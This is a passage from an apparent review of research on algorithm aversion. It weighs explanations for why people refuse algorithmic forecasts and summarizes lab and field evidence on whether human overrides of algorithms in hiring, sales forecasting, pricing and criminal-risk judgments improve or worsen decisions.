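In the three most serious stories, 49% of students refused the algorithm, compared with 29% in the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would consider serious decisions more carefully and choose the better option more often.

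These students weren't trying to keep the decision for themselves, because either the experts or the algorithm would do the task. For the same reason, overconfidence in their own forecasts can't explain their choice. Yet 39% knew the odds and still gave up money to have the experts do it.

It is less clear whether they did so from fear of blame. Nobody would actually have blamed them, and Filiz and colleagues varied the story but didn't measure how responsible the students felt. Some students may have thought it wrong for a machine to judge a criminal case, whoever got the blame. Others may have doubted the stated odds for self-driving cars but believed those for weather forecasts, which people already know computers do well. The algorithm was somewhat more popular for services that computers often perform today than for other services (68% against 53%), though the difference just missed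 statistical significance. A cleaner test would keep the service the same and change only the stakes, for instance by having the MRI scan check for either a tumour or a sprain.

Filiz and colleagues also describe studies with mixed results. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova found that the scale of the consequences did not affect how people reacted to an algorithm's errors. Utz, Wolfers and Göritz compared people who imagined making a decision with people who imagined being affected by it. If responsibility matters, the two groups should choose differently, but they did so in only one of three scenarios, which involved allocating ventilators to Covid-19 patients.

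The wish to avoid responsibility can also draw people to an algorithm. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) give the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid personal consequences if they are wrong. Whether fear of blame puts people off algorithms probably depends on what their bosses and clients think of algorithms.

A wish for credit should turn people against the algorithm more consistently, because a forecaster who succeeds by copying a model has little to be proud of. Dietvorst suggests that some people want to show mastery of a subject and feel that only nearly perfect forecasts do this, which would link the wish for credit to the desire for perfection. The wish for credit might also explain part of the premium that Owens and colleagues measured, since participants could earn the prize through their own knowledge only by betting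 on themselves.

### Losses and enjoyment

Loss aversion means that losing a dollar feels worse than gaining a dollar feels good. People might see handing over a decision as a loss in itself, and would then ask for more money to give up control than they would pay to get it. Sunstein and Gaffe give a different example, a bond trader who is less likely to use an algorithm that projects losses than one that projects returns, because she objects to the bad news rather than to the algorithm.

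Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, show that changing how a decision task is framed can reduce aversion to delegating it to an AI. For instance, a researcher could give people $10 and take back a dollar for each wrong answer, instead of paying a dollar for each right one, so that mistakes look like losses even though the earnings are the same.

A new frame can change behaviour even if loss aversion didn't cause the original refusal. Suppose someone would give up $3 to keep control of a decision, and refusing the algorithm costs her $2 on average, so she refuses. If a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good, describing the same $2 as a loss makes it feel like $4, and she accepts. The new frame makes accuracy more important to her without changing how much she values control or dislikes machines. A control premium measured with one frame may therefore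 not hold with another.

A simpler explanation is that people enjoy making the forecasts themselves. Forecasting share prices or guessing which applicants did well can be fun, and people often pay to play games that they expect to lose money on. But in Gubaydullina and colleagues' experiment, 56% of the students refused the fixed computer even though they had to make their own forecasts either way. Choosing it would have given them the computer's earnings as well as the fun of forecasting. They would have missed the excitement of having their earnings depend on their own forecasts, but it is hard to say how wanting that differs from wanting control.

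### What each explanation predicts

Besides a wish for agency and the motives already covered, the review by Sunstein and Gaffe lists a preference for the status quo, a tendency to follow the crowd, discomfort with new technology and a lack of understanding. These may all matter outside the laboratory. The evidence on lack of understanding is weak, as showing people how a model worked had no detectable effect in the bicycle experiment by Bohlen and colleagues. The review's headings also leave out some motives, namely the hope of a nearly perfect answer, the wish for credit, and enjoyment.

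The table shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only reason people refused the algorithm. An asterisk marks a prediction that researchers have tested while also measuring or varying the motive. The bottom row shows the overall pattern of results, whatever the motive.

| Explanation | Do people refuse human agents too? | Is a tiny adjustment enough? | Does accurate feedback cure it? | Does it vanish if the alternative is another person's forecast? |
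|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Yes | Only for people who are nearly indifferent | Yes* | Yes* |
| Hope of an exactly right answer | No, since humans are erratic too | No | Not if it covers only average error* | No |
| The algorithm misses what is special | No | No | Yes, if it covers unusual cases | No* |
| Fear of blame | No, if people can blame the agent | No | No | No |
| Wish for credit | Yes | Yes, if the forecast then feels like one's own | No | Yes |
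| Loss aversion about giving up a decision | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Enjoyment | Yes | Yes, if adjusting is enjoyable | No | Yes |
| Dislike of machines or their errors | No* | No | No* | No* |
| Intrinsic value of control | Yes* | Yes, if any say is enough | No | Yes |
| *What experiments have found* | *Yes, often more than algorithms* | *For many people* | *Sometimes* | *No, but fewer people refuse* |

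Some of the tested predictions failed. Overconfident people relied on the AI barely more after the tutorial by He and colleagues, and participants in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's study were even more reluctant to delegate to a human than to an AI. The lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues supported the prediction that people who value control will refuse human agents, though that experiment involved no algorithm.

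No single explanation accounts for every result in the bottom row. A wish for control would explain why people refuse human agents and why they find being able to make a tiny adjustment so attractive, but not why they turn against a model when the alternative is a stranger. Lower tolerance for errors by algorithms than by people explains why they prefer the stranger, but not why they refuse human agents. Different people may have different motives, and one person can have several.

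Explanations based on credit, enjoyment and the intrinsic value of control predict almost the same results, so researchers can't use these four questions to tell them apart. They can rule out enjoyment of the task by having everyone do it, even those who choose the algorithm, but credit is harder to remove. One way would be to pay people without ever telling them, or anyone else, whether their forecasts were right. This would give people who wanted credit much less reason to refuse the algorithm, without affecting those who valued control for its own sake.

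## Do overrides make decisions better or worse?

Overrides often make decisions worse, in laboratories and in companies. But they can help if the person making them knows something the algorithm doesn't and can tell which cases it applies to, so wanting to override an algorithm isn't always a mistake about accuracy.

### Correcting a few errors and adding noise elsewhere

Someone who knows about the broken leg in Paul Meehl's example also knows whose forecast to change. But such information justifies an override only if the model doesn't already include it. If an admissions officer raises an applicant's forecast because of a brilliant interview that the model already accounts for, she makes a mistake that Feddersen calls double counting.

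An officer with useful private information can still do harm by adjusting too many forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts how 100 applicants will do. For 95 of them, its errors range evenly from 0 to 20 percentiles, so they average 10. The other five were ill when they sat their tests, which the data don't show, and the model puts each of them 40 percentiles too low. The officer knows who was ill and cuts these five errors to 10 percentiles each. She also adjusts the other 95 forecasts, but those adjustments are guesses, as likely to move a forecast the wrong way as the right way.

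Guesses like these cancel out surprisingly often. If a forecast is 12 percentiles too low, moving it by 5 leaves an error of 7 or 17, which is still 12 on average. The harm comes from changing forecasts that were nearly right. One that was off by 1 will be off by 4 or 6 after she moves it by 5. In this example,

average harm to each of the 95 forecasts = (size of adjustment)² ÷ 40

so random adjustments of 5 percentiles add about 0.6 to the average error, and adjustments of 10 add 2.5.

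| What the officer does | Average absolute error for all 100 |
|---|---|
| Leaves the model alone | 11.5 |
| Corrects only the five | 10.0 |
| Corrects the five and moves the rest by 5 | 10.6 |
| Corrects the five and moves the rest by 10 | 12.4 |
| Moves every forecast by 5, the most she is allowed | 11.8 |

The harm from moving the ordinary forecasts by 10 percentiles outweighs the benefit of five excellent corrections. A strict limit on adjustments worked well for Dietvorst and colleagues, but here it would prevent the excellent corrections as well as the harmful changes. This officer would do better if she could overrule five forecasts completely, provided she chose the right applicants.

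### When people have the same information as the algorithm

A person without private information can improve on an algorithm only by using the same facts better. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people manage this in *Putting a human in the loop*. Their 292 participants, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, forecast the mathematics scores of 20 American high-school students. Dietvorst and colleagues had used the same task. Before each block of five forecasts, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person.

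The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. They also selected the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles.

A group of 108 people delegated fully, so the recommendation became their forecast. The other 184 could change each recommendation as much as they liked. Nobody learned during the experiment how accurate the forecasts were.

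| | Full delegation | Free adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in favour of the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the submitted forecasts (0–100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average absolute error | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Being allowed to adjust the algorithm's forecasts made people more willing to choose the algorithm. It also made them more confident in their forecasts, although those forecasts were slightly less accurate. All three differences were statistically significant.

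In Zurich, the right to adjust recommendations raised choices of the algorithm by 7 points, even though the alternative was another person whose recommendations people could adjust just as freely. In Study S5 by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, the right to adjust increased the use of a person's forecasts about as much as an algorithm's. The Zurich result may mean that people value the right to adjust partly as protection against mistakes they expect mainly from machines.

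Participants who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them, by about 11 percentiles on average. A good supervisor would leave most recommendations alone and change those that were badly wrong, but these participants changed the worst ones slightly less often and by slightly less. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off, by an average of 9.6 percentiles, and 64% of the rest by an average of 11.3.

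Participants had little chance of doing better than the model, because they saw only the facts it used. If a student looks strong on every measure and then does badly, neither the model nor a person could have predicted that from the profile. Participants were less likely to change very high and very low recommendations, perhaps because the profiles behind them were clearly strong or clearly weak.

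When people changed a recommendation, they moved it slightly less if it came from an algorithm than if it came from another person, by about 0.9 percentiles, although the two recommendations were nearly identical. Sele and Chugunova see this as a sign that people rely too much on automated advice. These smaller changes did not lead to a statistically significant difference in accuracy.

### Does judging first help people catch errors?

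People may miss an algorithm's errors because they see its answer before they have formed their own. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The participants also saw ratings from a supposed AI system, which agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

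About half of the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating.

| Share who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgment, in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
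| Confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 43% | 34% |

The gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. People who judged first did much better on the case the AI got wrong, but they lost most of this advantage once they saw the AI's rating. Of the 74, 49 were right before seeing it and only 32 were right afterwards.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer, while 67 settled on "medium". The error seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them. An organization that counted only how often its staff agreed with the algorithm would miss this harm.

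Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer evidence. The AI was wrong about three cases. When it wrongly pointed to guilt although the witnesses had cleared the defendant, people who judged before seeing its rating put the defendant's guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who saw the rating first. But after everyone had seen the rating and responded to it, only 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others were right about all three cases the AI got wrong.

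Judging first therefore protects a decision only if the first judgment still counts after the AI's answer appears. Agudo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting a person decide, using the AI for a second opinion, and having someone else examine any disagreement. They cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people forecast whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made their own forecast before seeing the algorithm's and then revised it, so judging first may help with some tasks.

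Bad automated advice can affect medical decisions too. In a study of electronic prescribing that Agudo and colleagues cite, errors rose by 57% when the software wrongly flagged a drug as unsuitable for the patient.

Outside the laboratory, people may rarely override algorithms, even when they are allowed to. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues think the officials probably don't know this figure, because the system doesn't display it.

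### Adjustments to company sales forecasts

Company forecasters often know things that their software doesn't, such as that a promotion is planned for next month. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts and their outcomes from four companies. In three of the companies, the forecasters' adjustments made the software's forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

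*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives more detail on the four companies, all based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. The food company's forecasters changed 91% of the forecasts from their expensive software. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. At the three companies other than the retailer, all this work reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points.

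Many adjustments were tiny, as if the forecasters wanted to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts discussed early, then accepted later ones unchanged as they got tired. Fildes and Goodwin think that large adjustments did better because forecasters look foolish if one goes wrong, so they usually have solid information before making one.

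A strict limit on adjustments would therefore block helpful corrections while still allowing tweaks that waste time. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every change, but none of the four companies did this effectively.

More than a third of the upward adjustments outside the retailer were in the wrong direction. For instance, a forecaster might raise a forecast from 600 units to 650 and then see sales of 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if these three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6.

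That figure may exaggerate the difference. If a company sells 100 units, its forecast can't be more than 100% too low, but it can be 300% too high, so an upward mistake can raise the average percentage error much more. The optimism still seems real, because the number of adjustments in the wrong direction doesn't depend on this measure.

At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. But forecast accuracy was an unfair measure of these overrides, because the forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to rarely run out, rather than the most likely sales. For that purpose, a number above expected sales can be sensible. The overrides may still have been poor, since the forecasters had never worked out how much extra stock was worth holding.

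Feddersen's review of other field studies also finds that specific knowledge helps. In five companies, managers' forecasts explained about a quarter of the variation that a statistical model had missed. Experienced warehouse planners did better than a statistical method only for products with highly variable sales. In another study, people who knew the particular products forecast significantly better, but those who knew only the industry did not.

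Some adjustments have little to do with accuracy. Feddersen notes that managers may change a forecast to show they have reviewed it, to please colleagues, or to keep up their skills in case the system fails.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (high potential), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The firms had constant trouble keeping staff, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. With the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

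The researchers could not tell whether a manager who preferred a yellow applicant to a green one had noticed something impressive in the interview or was biased or mistaken. But if managers overrule the test only when they know better, those who overrule it more often should end up with better workers. If they end up with worse workers, at least some of their overrides must come from bias or error.

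For each group of applicants, Hoffman and colleagues counted every pair in which the manager hired the lower-rated applicant and not the higher-rated one. They then calculated

exception rate = number of such pairs ÷ the most there could have been

Suppose a manager has to hire two people from three green applicants and two yellow ones. If he hires one of each, he has chosen a yellow over each of the two remaining greens, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have produced six, the maximum, so his exception rate is two out of six, or one third. The average exception rate in the data was 22%.

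The study covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than others' at the same location made hires who stayed in the job for about 6% less time. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more often. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above that average.

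The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. They found no sign that overrides improved it, as would be expected if the managers had been giving up some loyalty to get more productive workers.

Managers sometimes passed over a higher-rated applicant and hired that person in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired before them. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that could be due to chance. So overrides were most clearly mistakes when managers chose reds, the lowest-rated applicants.

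This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody chose at random which managers could overrule the test. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because all the greens had turned him down would look as if he had overruled the test. The results held when they looked only at groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely.

Hoffman and colleagues leave open the possibility that some managers have good private information. Human judgment may also be more useful in skilled jobs or where managers later work with the people they hire. The managers in this study generally didn't supervise their recruits, so they had less chance to learn from their hiring mistakes.

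### Experiments on merchants and prices

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer. Overall, merchants' overrides significantly reduced the profitability of a data-driven tool's decisions. But the merchants did better than the tool on products with growing sales, and worse on mature and declining ones. Growing products have short sales histories, so the tool has less data to learn from, and merchants' knowledge of the market is probably more useful.

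*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation on pricing between firms, has a similar result. A model of the salesperson set better prices in most cases, but human judgment was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

Two experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando separated good overrides from bad ones in advance (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). Algorithms set most of the company's prices, but managers can override them with larger discounts. The managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before the algorithm can. However, they propose the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can set a different one for each.

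The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers selected overrides that were predicted to do badly, using a company measure that compared the profit margins expected from the manager's price and the algorithm's. Blocking these overrides significantly increased profits.

The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked all overrides. This time revenue fell and profits did not change significantly. Overrides that scored well on the measure had increased profits, so blocking them did harm. A company that can predict which overrides are likely to work can accept those and block the rest.

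### Which partner is stronger?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

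| Comparison | Average effect (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | 0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was stronger, but when people were stronger, the combination did better than either alone.

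Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with results from Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same experimental design for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Since a review is either genuine or fake, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. It was wrong about just 27% of all reviews, so people had to be quite good at finding its mistakes. Someone who overruled 20 of every 100 answers and was right 8 times would reduce accuracy from 73% to 69%.

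The average also depends on the kind of work. It was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the second figure could be due to chance. Most research on algorithm aversion involves choices and forecasts, where the results were worse.

People might do better with more practice, but they can't learn when to override an algorithm unless they find out which of their overrides were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind this meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

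Compared with the better of the two alone, combining people and AI had an average effect of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when people also saw explanations of the AI's output (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). But the estimates are uncertain, and because none of the studies randomly varied feedback, other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

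Practice may also become less effective as AI improves. In Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, which end in mid-2023, people's final decisions tended to lower accuracy on tasks where AI outperformed people. AI probably now outperforms people on many more tasks.

### Is wider use worth the lost accuracy?

Even overrides that do some harm can be worth allowing if people would otherwise reject the algorithm. Sele and Chugunova's experiment couldn't show this benefit, because the two sources on offer were equally accurate. But often the alternative is people's own, less accurate forecasts. Then the average error among everyone offered the algorithm is

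share who use it × (algorithm's error + harm from overrides) + share who refuse it × error of their own forecasts

In the mathematics-score experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model's forecasts were off by about 18.2 percentiles, and those of people working alone by 24.5. When people couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% accepted the model. If overrides add 0.6 percentiles of error, as in Zurich, allowing them lowers the average error as long as more than 52% of people accept the model. If overrides add 2 percentiles, more than 69% have to accept it.

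Between 68% and 77% of people have accepted adjustable models in experiments of this kind. At these rates, slightly harmful overrides are easily worth allowing, and overrides that add 2 percentiles of error roughly break even. This is only a rough estimate because it combines results from different groups, and people who refuse a model may forecast better or worse than others.

An organization that can require its staff to use an algorithm has less need to win them over by allowing overrides. At Zalando, the algorithm's price stands unless a manager changes it, so overrides are useful only if they improve the prices. There may still be other reasons to allow them. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting managers' discretion could demoralize them.

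Average accuracy also leaves out rare disasters. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention automatic pricing systems that priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at a penny each, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who saw those prices could have corrected them without private information. An experiment with 20 ordinary forecasts is unlikely to include such an error, so it will underestimate the value of being able to override the algorithm.

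Wanting the right to override an algorithm is therefore different from using that right badly. The right does no harm until someone uses it, and a person who plans to use it only in cases like a broken leg or an absurd price has a good reason to want it. People go wrong mainly by changing too many forecasts when they know no more than the algorithm does.

Even that mistake can cost little. In Zurich, the bonus fell by 3 Swiss francs for every 5 percentiles of error, so an extra 0.6 percentiles cost roughly 0.36 francs, or about 6% of the average bonus. People in Freundt and colleagues' main experiment paid a similar premium, 5%, to choose between lotteries they liked equally. But they knew the price of choosing, while the forecasters in Zurich got no feedback on what their adjustments cost.

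Most of the Zurich participants thought that a human should almost always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. Sele and Chugunova suggest that they either didn't realize that human adjustments reduce accuracy or were willing to accept some loss for oversight. Participants who expected their adjustments to improve the forecasts overestimated their skill. But if a participant would have given up a third of a franc to keep a say in the forecasts, a slightly larger average error doesn't mean she made a mistake.
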